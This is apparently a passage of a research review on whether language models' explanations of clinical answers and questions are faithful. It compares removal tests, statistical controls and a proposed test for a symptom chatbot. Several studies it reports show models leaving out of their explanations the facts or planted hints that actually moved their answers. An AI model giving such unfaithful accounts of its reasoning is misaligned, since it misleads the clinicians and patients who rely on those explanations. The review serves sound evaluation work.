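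The cases came from MedQA, a collection of exam questions that Wong and colleagues also used to test MedClarify. A typical question describes a patient in a paragraph and offers four or five answers. Tests that remove findings from a case, known as ablation studies, are rare in medicine. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reviewed the available methods and identified one clinical ablation study, also on multiple-choice questions, though its search wasn't meant to be exhaustive.

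### Comparing what a model cites with what moves its answer

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) divides each case into concepts, which are pieces of information that could have been different, such as the patient's age, blood pressure or medical history. A second language model, GPT-4o, listed the concepts in each case, about ten on average. It then rewrote the case once for each concept, removing only that information.

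For each concept, the researchers measured two things. The first is its causal effect, which is how far the model's answers shift when the concept disappears. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so they collected 50 answers to the original case and 50 to each rewritten one. They compared the two sets with a standard measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

effect = Σ p(answer | rewritten case) × ln [ p(answer | rewritten case) ÷ p(answer | original case) ]

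The effect is zero if the model gives each answer as often in one version as in the other. Suppose it chooses A in 80 percent of runs on the original version and B in the rest. If removing a finding makes the split 50–50, the effect is 0.22. If the split only moves to 75–25, the effect is 0.007. Fifty answers give a rough estimate, so Matton and colleagues used a statistical model that assumes concepts of the same type, such as clinical tests, have effects of similar size.

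The second measurement, the explanation-implied effect, is the fraction of the model's explanations that imply the concept influenced its answer. GPT-4o judged whether each explanation implied this.

Faithfulness is the correlation between the two measurements across the concepts in a case. It approaches 1 if the model most often cites the concepts that most affect its answers, and is negative if the model tends to cite those with less effect.

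Matton and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 30 questions. All three are several generations old by late 2026. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 0.30. With so few questions, the scores are imprecise. The 90 percent credible interval runs from 0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude, so the models could easily rank differently on another set of questions.

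### The patient who was alert and oriented

One case shows what a low score can mean. A 19-year-old woman collapses at cheerleading practice, with low blood pressure and a slow pulse. In the emergency department she is alert and oriented, and the staff note that she is anorexic. She insists that she is fat and refuses intravenous fluids and meals. The question is which long-term treatment is best.

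Claude usually chose cognitive-behavioural therapy. When the researchers removed the statement that the patient was alert and oriented, it most often chose inpatient psychiatric therapy. Her mental state had by far the largest effect of the nine concepts, but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations.

| Finding | Effect on Claude's answers | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert and oriented on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
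| Refuses fluids and meals | 0.10 | 96% |
| Blood pressure and pulse | 0.07 | 100% |
| Believes she is fat | 0.07 | 100% |
| Anorexia | 0.04 | 100% |

Matton and colleagues point out that the effect may be medically reasonable, because an alert patient may be less likely to need inpatient care. But a doctor reading the explanations would conclude that the patient's mental state made no difference, and might then expect the same recommendation for a confused patient.

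In another case, the patient's living conditions had the largest effect on Claude's answers, at 1.32, compared with 0.38 for the next concept. Claude left living conditions out of 84 percent of its explanations.

The last row of the table is weaker evidence because the rewritten case still described a woman who thought she was fat and refused to eat. Claude always cited anorexia, and removing it hardly affected the answer, but Matton and colleagues suspect that the model could infer it from those details. A small effect is therefore poor evidence that a model ignored a finding it cited. If removing a finding the model never cited has a large effect, that is better evidence that the explanation left something out, provided the rewriting removed only that finding.

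GPT-4o's edits were sometimes faulty. When it removed a patient's sex, it left "he" and "his" in the text. When it removed an ultrasound result showing a mass, it kept the question about which cells "this adnexal mass" came from. It also listed one patient's chest pain, sweating and nausea twice, once as the reason for the visit and once as the symptoms. Matton and colleagues judged the rewriting good overall, but any single result could come from a faulty edit.

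### The Causal Faithfulness Score

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, used a simpler test on more models and questions. A model answers an exam question and cites five clinical concepts in support. The researchers remove the explicit mention of one concept from the question, ask again, and count the concept as causal if the answer changes. They do this for each concept and calculate:

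Causal Faithfulness Score = cited concepts whose removal changes the answer ÷ all cited concepts

In their worked example, a newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. Her mother took lithium and has a history of alcohol use disorder. The task is to choose the most likely finding on further evaluation. GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone and gave DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, as the reason.

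| Cited concept | Answer after removal | How the researchers counted it |
|---|---|---|
| Small jaw and cleft palate | Unchanged | Unused |
| Heart defect | Changed | Causal |
| Mother's substance use | Unchanged | Unused |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed | Causal |
| Low parathyroid function | Changed | Causal |

Three of the five removals changed the answer, so the score is 0.60.

Bolla and colleagues ran the test on 150 questions with six models, including GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma, which Google tuned on medical text, and a smaller model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. On average, only 23.3 percent of the cited concepts, or fewer than 1.2 of the five, changed the answer when removed. MiniMax-M2.5 had the lowest score, 0.13, and the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output had the highest, 0.33.

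Symptoms scored lowest of the concept types Bolla and colleagues compared, at 19.2 percent, and anatomical findings scored highest, at 31.8 percent. They advise clinicians to be careful with explanations that rely on symptoms. This would matter a great deal for symptom checkers, which mostly ask about symptoms. However, the symptom figure comes from only 156 concepts, too few to distinguish it from the 21.2 percent for disease processes.

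Correct answers scored lower than incorrect ones (0.212 against 0.398), and questions that a model answered more consistently also had lower scores (a correlation of −0.466). Both results seem counterintuitive, but Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then cite plausible findings to justify them. They also caution that the test measures only how sensitive the answers are to edits, and could overestimate or underestimate how much a model uses a concept.

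### A finding can matter without being necessary

Suppose a model recommends an urgent appointment to anyone with a new headache who has either a tender scalp or jaw pain on chewing. The 67-year-old has both, and the model cites both. If a tester removes either finding, the other still produces the recommendation, so the Causal Faithfulness Score is 0 out of 2, although the model used exactly the findings it cited.

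If the model had required both findings, the score would be 2 out of 2. The score therefore measures whether each finding was necessary, given everything else in the case. The backup rule for new headaches caused the same difficulty, but it is common in exam questions because their writers often include several clues to one diagnosis. When Bolla and colleagues removed the findings about the newborn's jaw and palate, the heart defect was still in the case, so the unchanged answer doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini had ignored them.

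Redundant clues could also explain why correct answers scored lower. If an easy question has four clues pointing to the right answer, removing one leaves three, while the answer to a hard question may depend on a single finding. Scores did rise with difficulty. MiniMax averaged 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones, although only 23 questions were hard. Bolla and colleagues attribute the low scores on easy questions to shortcuts, but a model that used every clue would produce the same pattern.

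Removing several concepts together would help distinguish these explanations. Five concepts make 31 combinations, so testing every combination would take about six times as many runs as testing each concept alone. Removing all five at once would be a good first test because it needs fewer runs. If the answer stayed the same, the cited findings were not necessary even as a group.

That result would still need careful interpretation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model may disregard the text it receives and answer from stored knowledge. Models have continued to judge whether a text was positive or negative after researchers removed every word that expressed a feeling. A model that remembered an exam question from its training could likewise give the right answer with most of the case missing. According to the paper, an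 unchanged answer can then count as evidence against the explanation, because it cited findings the model didn't need. The paper also warns that heavy editing can make a text so unnatural that the model refuses to answer.

Another problem with the newborn example is that DiGeorge syndrome and low parathyroid function are conclusions GPT-4o-mini drew rather than findings about the baby. The case as printed by Bolla and colleagues mentions neither, except that one answer option is a low level of parathyroid hormone. If the researchers had nothing to remove, the model received the same question twice and changed its answer by chance. If they edited the answer option, they changed the available answers rather than the evidence. Without these two concepts, the score would be one out of three, or 0.33.

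Researchers can test whether a conclusion influenced the answer by changing the conclusion in the model's reasoning instead of in the case. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) describes how to do this inside the model by altering the internal activity that corresponds to a written step and checking whether the answer changes as predicted. In Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, 76.9 percent of the steps passed this test, compared with 11.3 percent when the intervention targeted random positions. Editing the written reasoning instead gave 88.2 percent. The comparison, which did not use medical questions, shows that a test based on edited text can also make explanations look more faithful than they are.

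### Answers that change by themselves

Bolla and colleagues also reworded the newborn question three times without removing any clinical details. GPT-4o-mini changed its answer for one of the three versions, so the change after the heart defect was removed may have had nothing to do with the defect.

Even identical wording can produce different answers. Suppose a model answers A in 90 percent of runs and B in the other 10 percent. Two runs will then disagree 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If a researcher deleted an irrelevant detail between the runs, the test would show a false causal effect 18 percent of the time.

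Bolla and colleagues asked each model every question ten times and reported how consistent the answers were. The third column below uses their figures to estimate how often the answer would change even if nobody edited the question. The lower estimate assumes all the variation comes from questions on which the model is evenly split between answers. The higher one assumes the variation is the same for every question and is spread across all the other options.

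| Model | Answer consistency | Estimated changes without an edit | Causal Faithfulness Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 0.08–0.15 | 0.25 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.83 | 0.17–0.30 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.92 | 0.08–0.15 | 0.33 |
| MiniMax | 0.91 | 0.09–0.17 | 0.13 |
| MedGemma | 0.96 | 0.04–0.08 | 0.23 |
| OpenBioLLM | 0.73 | 0.27–0.45 | 0.28 |

Chance could account for the whole score for GLM-4.7, MiniMax and OpenBioLLM. It probably couldn't for the other three models, so the edits seem to have had some effect on them. These estimates assume that the removal test and the repeated runs used the same temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. Bolla and colleagues give the temperature only for the repeated runs. If it was lower in the removal test, chance would have caused fewer changes there.

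Random variation alone could produce the negative link between consistency and the score. If a model gives the same answer ten times out of ten, removing an irrelevant detail will rarely seem to change it. If the model splits 60–40 between two answers, the same removal will seem to change the answer 48 percent of the time. Inconsistent answers would score higher even if no cited concept had any effect, so the correlation doesn't show that the consistent models were relying on shortcuts.

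The gap between correct and incorrect answers could arise in a similar way, because the test compares all five removals with one original answer. Take the model that answers A in 90 percent of runs, and suppose A is correct. If its original answer is A, chance changes alone give an average score of 0.1. If its original answer is B, nearly every later run gives A, and the average score is 0.9. The wrong answer looks far more faithful, although the removals did nothing. The gap would be smaller if Bolla and colleagues classed each question by the model's usual answer, but models may still vary more on the questions they tend to get wrong.

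The researchers could measure how much of this is chance by repeating the unedited question as many times as they ask the edited versions and counting how often the answer changes. As a second control, they could remove an uncited, irrelevant detail of similar length, because any edit might change the model's answer. They would count a cited concept as causal only if removing it changed the answer more often than either control did. If the negative link remained after subtracting the chance changes, Bolla and colleagues would have a much stronger case.

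In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) used both kinds of control in a study of general-knowledge questions. The model always picked the most probable next word, and repeating the unedited question gave the same choice in all 1,264 cases. Irrelevant sentences still changed some choices, and did so more often when Rastogi added them to the description of an option the model had said it rejected than to the description of one it hadn't mentioned. A study therefore still needs an irrelevant edit as a control when the randomness is turned off.

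Matton and colleagues compared 50 answers with 50, so chance was less likely to distort their results. But their measure of causal effect can't fall below zero, so random variation tends to inflate very small effects. The difference between 0.02 and 0.04 may be noise, but Claude's 0.32 for mental state is much harder to explain that way.

### Redacting the quoted passage

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues tested newer commercial models, including ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, on 100 MedQA questions. The models gave up to five reasoning steps and supported each one with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with the word "REDACTED" and asked the question again. Depending on the model, 10 to 12 percent of the redactions changed the answer.

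In one of their examples, a six-month-old boy sees a doctor about "recurrent bacterial infections". Redacting those words removes little information, because the next sentence still says that he has been in hospital several times for his bacterial infections. Afolabi and colleagues call their result a lower bound on how much the steps influence the answers, since redacting one step at a time can't reveal how several work together.

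They also found that redactions corrected wrong answers more often than they spoiled right ones (31 percent against 5 percent for ChatGPT). Afolabi and colleagues consider this likely evidence of unfaithful reasoning, though not proof. But ChatGPT got only eight of the 100 questions wrong at first, and a model that got a question wrong by chance may well get it right on a second try, even without the redaction.

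Another of their experiments avoids most of these problems because it added information instead of removing it. The researchers ended each question with a hint that named a wrong option as the correct answer. Without the hint, the three models answered 87 to 91 percent of the questions correctly. With it, they chose the hinted option 74 to 85 percent of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it in about half of the cases.

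The effect was too large for chance to produce or for redundant clues to hide. Like the cheerleader's mental state, the hint had a strong influence, but the explanations often left it out. A patient can give a similar hint by typing "I think it's migraine" at the start of a conversation. If that leads a chatbot to ask about bright light, its explanation might cite only the headache.

### Explanations that help predict a model's answers

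Other researchers have found that models' explanations do carry information about their behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) assume that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. For example, a model might read a description of a man with chest pain, decide whether he has heart disease and explain its decision. A second model then predicts what the first would decide about a similar patient who differs in one or two details, such as age. It predicts once without seeing the explanation and once after seeing it.

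The researchers measure how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises prediction accuracy from 75 to 83 percent, it provides 8 of the 25 possible percentage points of improvement, a gain of 32 percent.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Three of their seven datasets were medical, and the others covered subjects such as income and moral dilemmas. The explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11 to 37 percent. The average gain across models ranged from 6.0 percent for moral dilemmas to 42.8 percent for diabetes.

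They also measured the effect of random variation, which limits how well anyone can predict a model. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer could have achieved a gain of at most 77.8 percent. The actual gain was 35.6 percent, so most of the shortfall had causes other than random variation.

These results don't contradict the low scores from the removal tests. The model that recommends an urgent appointment for a tender scalp or jaw pain could produce the explanation "Either of these symptoms is enough." A reader could use this to predict its advice for patients with one symptom, both or neither, yet the Causal Faithfulness Score would still be zero for the patient with both.

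An explanation can also help with prediction without reporting what caused the answer. Mayne and colleagues replaced some explanations with ones written by a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 percent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 percent with the substitutes. In the other four families, the difference was between 1.7 and 3.0 points. Around nine-tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a model with no access to the original model's reasoning. Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves.

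Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations also helped people predict a model's answers to general-knowledge questions. Explanations written after an answer can't have caused it, but they still helped language models predict what the answering model would do next, slightly more than step-by-step reasoning did. With the weaker of two predictors, they raised accuracy by an average of 31.5 percentage points, compared with 30.2 for step-by-step reasoning.

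Explanations that are good on average can also include some very bad ones. In the experiments by Mayne and colleagues, 5 to 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Mayne and colleagues caution that their measure describes the average case and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

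## Testing a stated reason for seeking missing information

A clinical system asks a patient for information it doesn't yet have, and the reason it gives often includes a claim about what the answer could change. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, tested such claims by hiding medical results from a program and then restoring them.

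### Would the missing result change the prediction?

The study used the records of people with mild cognitive impairment, a loss of memory or thinking ability that sometimes progresses to dementia. A prediction model estimated each person's probability of developing Alzheimer's dementia within three years. It drew on six types of data: demographics, cognitive tests, an MRI scan, a PET scan for the protein amyloid, spinal fluid and a genetic test. The records contained all six for 307 people, 91 of whom later developed the disease.

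Kamalov hid every possible combination of the scans, the spinal fluid results and the genetic test, all of which clinics often lack. Four language models then wrote 51,200 short reports for a doctor on 40 of the patients, using the prediction and a table of how much each type of data had contributed to it. These contributions are Shapley values, which average how much the prediction changes when one type of data is added to each possible combination of the others.

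Another language model split the reports into single claims of five types. The examples below are invented.

| Type of claim | Example | How the study checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | "The amyloid scan supports this estimate." | The scan must be among the available data |
| Direction | "Her memory score raises the risk." | The score's contribution must be positive |
| Ranking | "Memory matters more here than the MRI." | Its contribution must be larger |
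| Confidence | "This estimate is fairly certain." | Five versions of the prediction model must roughly agree |
| Acquisition | "Testing her spinal fluid would change this estimate." | Restore the result and run the prediction again |

A claim that the spinal fluid result would change the estimate was correct if restoring the result moved the prediction by at least 10 percentage points. Otherwise, the correct claim was that it wouldn't. The next table shows how often acquisition claims were correct under four sets of instructions. The open-weight models are from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 is from Anthropic.

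| Instructions to the language model | Three open-weight models | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a report | 38.7% | 16.8% |
| The same, with the missing tests named | 26.8% | 6.3% |
| Fill in a template | 40.5% | 81.5% |
| Fill in a template and revise any claim that fails the check | 69.4% | 99.9% |

The top two rows are based on only 149 to 334 claims each, from thousands of reports. The software that extracted claims probably missed many. Of 50 reports that a language model annotated and a physician reviewed, 15 discussed the value of a missing test, but the software found such a claim in only one.

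Before the models revised their claims, the checking program restored the result and showed them which claims were wrong. It then marked the revised claims by the same restoration, so the figures in the bottom row don't show that the models had learned to judge a test's value. Even with this feedback, the open-weight models did no better than if they had always written "this would not change the estimate". That answer would have been right about 74 percent of the time, because restoring a result moved the prediction by 10 points in only 26 percent of the cases they made claims about.

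Kamalov concludes that the open-weight models overrated the missing tests and Claude underrated them, but the study's counts suggest that both mostly overrated them. When Claude was wrong, it had predicted a change that didn't happen about five times as often as it had failed to predict one that did.

Some reports also cited missing data as evidence. The prediction model had filled each gap with a substitute, such as an average value, and 12 to 23 percent of the credit for its predictions went to data it didn't have. A chatbot could easily make the same mistake in a patient interview by writing "since your jaw doesn't hurt" to a patient it had never asked. Naming the missing tests in the instructions cut the error about twentyfold in the open-weight models, but it also led the smaller ones to report some tests as missing when they weren't.

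The dementia system doesn't interview anyone or choose which test to request. An acquisition claim describes how a result would be used, like telling a patient "we use your answer to decide how soon you should see a doctor", so it isn't a selection reason. A spinal fluid test might well change the estimate, but that wouldn't explain why a system asked for it before an amyloid scan, which changed the estimate more often.

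Kamalov also had the missing results, whereas in an interview the patient's answer isn't known in advance. Suppose a result would change the prediction for one of three patients. It would be fair to tell all three "This could change your estimate", but restoring their actual results would support that statement for only one. Kamalov suggests running the model on hypothetical values instead. An information-gain program does something similar when it works through each possible answer.

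### A test for a question put to a patient

No published study appears to test whether the reasons a clinical system gives for its questions are faithful. Jiang and colleagues call faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate clinical reasoning. The available scoring schemes measure other qualities. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) rates whether a model's requests for information are relevant and well prioritised. *CAREAgent* (2026) scores the medical plausibility of the reasons for a model's clinical orders.

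The methods for such a test already exist, though, and a tester could combine them. Suppose a chatbot tells the 67-year-old with the new headache:

> You are 67 and your jaw hurts when you chew, so I'm asking whether your scalp is sore. Your answer will help decide how soon you should see a doctor.

The tester first saves the conversation as it stood just before this message, including the developer's instructions, the patient's profile and everything typed so far. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, researchers similarly stopped consultations at four points and gave the stored history to a fresh copy of a model, to check whether a simulated patient answered consistently. The tester could restart the chatbot in the same way.

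The tester then lets the chatbot continue from the frozen point 20 times and counts how often its next question is about the scalp. This gives the baseline rate. They repeat the 20 runs with each cited fact removed, and again with edits to facts that the chatbot didn't cite. The results might look like this:

| Version of the conversation | Runs that ask about the scalp |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 14 of 20 |
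| Age removed (cited) | 5 of 20 |
| Jaw pain removed (cited) | 13 of 20 |
| Occupation removed (not cited) | 14 of 20 |
| Another uncited sentence reworded | 12 of 20 |

Removing the age lowers the rate by 45 percentage points. If age had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about once in a hundred times (Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts). This supports the chatbot's claim about age. The chatbot asks the question almost as often when jaw pain is left out, so the results give no support to its claim about jaw pain.

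But 20 runs are too few to show that jaw pain made no difference. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of removing it goes from a fall of 32 percentage points to a rise of 23. The tester would need about 90 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 70 to 50 percent, and nearly 1,400 of each to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 70 to 65 percent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual formula for error bars can mislead when there are few runs, so a tester with only 20 should use a method designed for small samples.

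The uncited edits control for the effect of editing itself, like the irrelevant sentences in Rastogi's study. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed 14.9 percent of its answers. Paraphrasing a sentence instead changed 14.1 percent. In another experiment, on triage, 14 of 24 effects were larger than the model's random variation, but only 2 of those 14 were clearly larger than the effect of paraphrasing.

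In the invented results, 5 of 20 differs less from the reworded version's 12 of 20 than from the baseline. A gap as large as the one between 5 and 12 would arise by chance about one time in twenty, so the tester should do more runs before relying on it. The control edit should also change about as many words as the removal does, because Yang and colleagues found that longer paraphrases generally changed more answers.

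Irrelevant text can also affect how much a system asks. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports that when agents lacked evidence they needed, adding irrelevant records led them to make 1.0 to 1.2 more requests for information per task.

### Removing the age or changing it

The chatbot may have asked about the scalp in only 5 of 20 runs because it didn't know the patient's age and asked for that instead. The tester should therefore read what it asked in the other 15 runs. If most of those questions were "How old are you?", the tester can learn little from the result about why the chatbot asked about the scalp.

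Changing the age avoids this problem. If being older was part of the reason, the chatbot should ask the scalp question less often when the age is changed to 30, and about as often as before when it is changed to 68. The tester also has to change every other mention of the age, including any in the chatbot's own earlier messages.

The measured effect of a patient's sex on triage advice can depend on which versions of the case are compared. Qi Han Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three language models one description of a patient with a constant headache, blurred vision and morning nausea. Only the stated age and sex varied, and each model answered every version 30 times. GPT-5.4-mini recommended the emergency room in 93 percent of runs when the patient was a 38-year-old man, 73 percent when the patient was a woman and 100 percent when the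 sex wasn't stated. A tester who removed the word "man" would find an effect of 7 percentage points, and one who changed it to "woman" would find 20, although neither difference is clearly more than chance in 30 runs.

The effect of a fact can also depend on the rest of the case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 97 percent of the 25-year-old men to the emergency room and 7 percent of the 25-year-old women, but it sent all of the 65-year-olds. A test on the 67-year-old alone could therefore miss a factor that matters a great deal for younger patients.

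A tester could adapt Wong's design to questions with little change, by counting runs that ask about the scalp instead of runs that recommend the emergency room. The study had no paraphrased version as a control, but wording alone is unlikely to explain differences as large as 90 points. It also does not report checking whether the models' written reasoning mentioned the patient's sex.

### Checking how the system uses the answer

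The chatbot's message also included the claim that the answer would help decide how soon the patient should see a doctor. Checking this claim requires a separate experiment, in which the tester keeps the question in the conversation, answers "yes" in some runs and "no" in others, and lets the interview finish.

Suppose the chatbot recommends a same-day appointment in 18 of 20 runs after a "yes" and 17 of 20 after a "no". These results give no sign that it uses the answer as promised, even if age really was the reason it asked. If the figures were 18 and 6, the promise would hold for this patient, whatever had led to the question. The tester doesn't need to know whether the patient's scalp is sore, because the promise is about how either answer could affect the recommendation.

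To compare whole systems, a tester would have to combine the results for many questions. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use a score that penalises both leaving out a real influence and claiming a false one:

score = √(share of real influences cited × share of non-influences left uncited)

If a chatbot cited 8 of the 10 facts that affected its questions and 5 of the 10 that didn't, it would score √(0.8 × 0.5), or 0.63. A chatbot that cited every fact about every patient would score zero.

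Hase and Potts applied the score to general reasoning questions, where they trained models to report hints that had influenced their answers. Training raised one model's score by about 35 points, but the improvement didn't extend to hints against an answer. In an interview, a comparable influence would be a fact, such as a recent normal eye test, that made the chatbot drop a rival question. A reason that covered only the facts in favour of the scalp question could omit that fact.

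### Replay, recompute or resample

A rule-based engine normally asks the same question each time it runs the same case, so the tester needs only one run per version and a log of the rule that triggered the question. The tester replays the case without the age and checks whether the rule still applies. If a backup rule produces the same question, the log will show that too.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, built a hospital system that keeps this kind of log, although it relies on a trained model. The model assigns a probability to every option, and fixed rules turn the probabilities into actions. For example, the system orders a laboratory test if the probability for ordering it now is at least 0.5. At each step it records the patient data, the question put to the model, the probabilities and the rule, so a reviewer can see how close the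 other options came.

Bao and colleagues tested the system on 546 emergency admissions. In one experiment, they removed one source of evidence at a time and had the system repeat the diagnosis. In the 37 pancreatitis cases with results for lipase and amylase, two enzymes doctors measure to detect pancreatitis, removing those results lowered the system's accuracy by 54.1 percentage points. Removing any other source made no difference in those cases. They ran similar experiments on its choice of treatment, but not on why it requested a particular test.

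The log would make that experiment possible. In one case, a chest scan raised the probability of a blood clot in the lung from 0.45 to 0.96. A tester could go back to the step before the scan, remove an earlier result and see whether the probability of ordering the scan falls. The log would show a fall from 0.95 to 0.85, which counting questions over 20 runs would probably miss.

If the engine ranks questions by information gain, or by a score that includes harm, the tester recomputes the ranking. The earlier example counted an unnecessary appointment as 1 unit of harm and a missed case of arteritis as 5, and the scalp question was the better choice when the probability of arteritis was 0.2. For a 30-year-old, the program might use a probability of 0.001. It would then recommend care at home however the patient answered the scalp or light question, so neither would be worth asking. That result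 would support the stated reason, "because you are over 50".

The tester also needs the scores of the rival questions. Suppose removing the jaw pain lowers the scalp question's score from 0.30 to 0.20, and the runner-up's from 0.25 to 0.15. The jaw pain raised both scores by the same amount, so it didn't affect which of the two questions ranked higher. With a system like MedClarify, the tester also needs to resample, because the formula depends on a language model's output, which can vary between runs.

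Testing a chatbot requires generating new replies as well as replaying the log. *Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that pauses a simulated medical case, lets researchers question the language models playing the doctors, and reruns the case with different evidence. The tool stores the models' replies so that a rerun under the same conditions gives the same result. A stored reply can reproduce the scalp question exactly, but it can't show whether the chatbot would usually ask it. To find that out, the tester has to bypass the stored replies, which the tool allows.

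Moore and colleagues also obtained a reason for *not* seeking information. They asked the model playing a psychiatrist why nobody had ordered a test for strep, a bacterial infection, and got the answer, "Because we don't do strep tests. That is done by a pediatrician." The model produced this plausible reason afterwards, so it may not be why the test wasn't ordered. To test it, a researcher could rerun the consultation with the model playing a paediatrician and count how often it ordered the test.

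Some researchers turn random sampling off. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) did this so that differences would come from the phrases it added to each case. This takes fewer runs, but the tester would then see only whether the scalp question appears, and would lose the baseline rate of 14 in 20. If the product patients use has sampling on, the test should too.

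The test should also go through the same app or website, where possible. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) describes how to check whether the route used to reach a model affects its answers. The researchers asked a model the same health questions several times through each route, then compared how much the answers differed between routes with how much they differed between repeated runs on one route.

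### "Everyone is asked this"

Sometimes a system asks every patient the same question, so no fact about a particular patient explains why it was asked. *Evaluating the Challenges of LLMs in Real-world Medical Follow-up* (2025) examined 32 patient follow-up forms, most with 10 to 50 questions, and had chatbots ask the questions in conversation. A patient might think such a chatbot had chosen each question for them, when it was working through the form.

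A language model's instructions can also contain a checklist. *TrustMed-RL* (2026) instructs the model playing the doctor to cover a list of topics "roughly in order", including past illnesses, medicines, surgery and family history. If this model asks about relatives with heart disease, the true reason may be that family history comes next on the list. Only someone with access to the instructions can test this directly, by deleting that topic and checking whether the model asks the question less often.

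In the removal test, a fixed question, one that every patient gets, would appear in 20 of 20 runs whichever fact the tester removed. A question that any of several facts could trigger would too. To tell the two apart, the tester can substitute a completely different patient, such as a 25-year-old with a cough. The fixed question will still appear. But 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 84 percent for the question, so the questionnaire or the code is better evidence that every patient gets it than any number of runs.

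The wording also has to match the rule. More than half of the 32 follow-up forms had branches, where one answer determines which questions come next. If a question appears only after the patient reports a headache, "we ask everyone this" is false, but "we ask everyone with a headache this" is true. Red-flag questions often work this way. If a system asked every headache patient about their scalp, it could tell the 67-year-old:

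> We ask everyone with a new headache this question. A sore scalp can be a sign of a condition that needs urgent treatment, but most people with a headache don't have it.

This explanation gives both why the system chose the question and the question's medical purpose. It may worry the patient less than a reason that cites their age and their jaw, because it doesn't imply that their answers raised a suspicion. If a system asked only because of those answers, the same reassurance would be false.

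## What patient studies of explanations have measured

Researchers who study symptom checkers with members of the public have mostly measured whether explanations make people trust the software, understand it or want to use it. In most of their experiments the software explained a diagnosis, and in few did it explain why it asked a question. Their results are still relevant to questions, because a company that adds a "why?" button will probably judge it by the same ratings.

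### Patients who don't know why the checker is asking

You and Gui (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis through AI-enabled Chatbot-based Symptom Checkers*, examined the features of chatbot symptom checkers, analysed users' reviews of them and interviewed users. Among other complaints, users felt that the questions were hard to understand and the ways to enter symptoms were inflexible. *Chatbots as conversational healthcare services* (2020) found only one chatbot, Buoy, that let users ask why it was asking each question. The paper describes this feature as valuable because a reason can ease privacy worries about sensitive questions.

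For *Exploring and Promoting Diagnostic Transparency and Explainability in Online Symptom Checkers* (2021), Tsai, You and colleagues interviewed 25 users about the explanations they needed. The chatbots' questions often confused the users, according to Penn State's article on the research, *Explanations in online symptom checkers could improve user trust*. The users also couldn't tell which symptoms had led to the diagnosis and advice. One participant wanted the app to show "which answers I gave have led me to this diagnosis".

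The team then built a COVID-19 symptom checker with three styles of explanation and tried it on 20 people in a laboratory.

| Style | What the participant saw | What it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale-based | An explanation after each question | Why the checker asked |
| Feature-based | A personal summary based on their answers | The recommendation |
| Example-based | A patient with identical answers who got the same recommendation | The recommendation |

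Tsai and colleagues found that explanations significantly improved several aspects of the user experience, and Penn State reports that participants became more confident in the checker's accuracy. But only the rationale-based style could give a reason for a question. A general improvement could have come from the summaries at the end, so it is weak evidence about the effect of explaining the questions alone.

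Some of the added explanations cited guidelines from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Citing a guideline truly explains why a question was chosen only if the developer took the question from that guideline, and participants could not tell whether this was the case.

### Ratings of explanations that no program produced

Woodcock and colleagues looked at ten commercial symptom checkers and found that they typically explained a diagnosis in one sentence. The sentence either listed one or two supporting symptoms or gave the number of people with the same symptoms who had received that diagnosis. To test these two forms, the researchers recruited 750 healthy people in the UK. Each watched a roughly three-minute video of a chatbot consultation that ended in a diagnosis of migraine or temporal (giant cell) arteritis.

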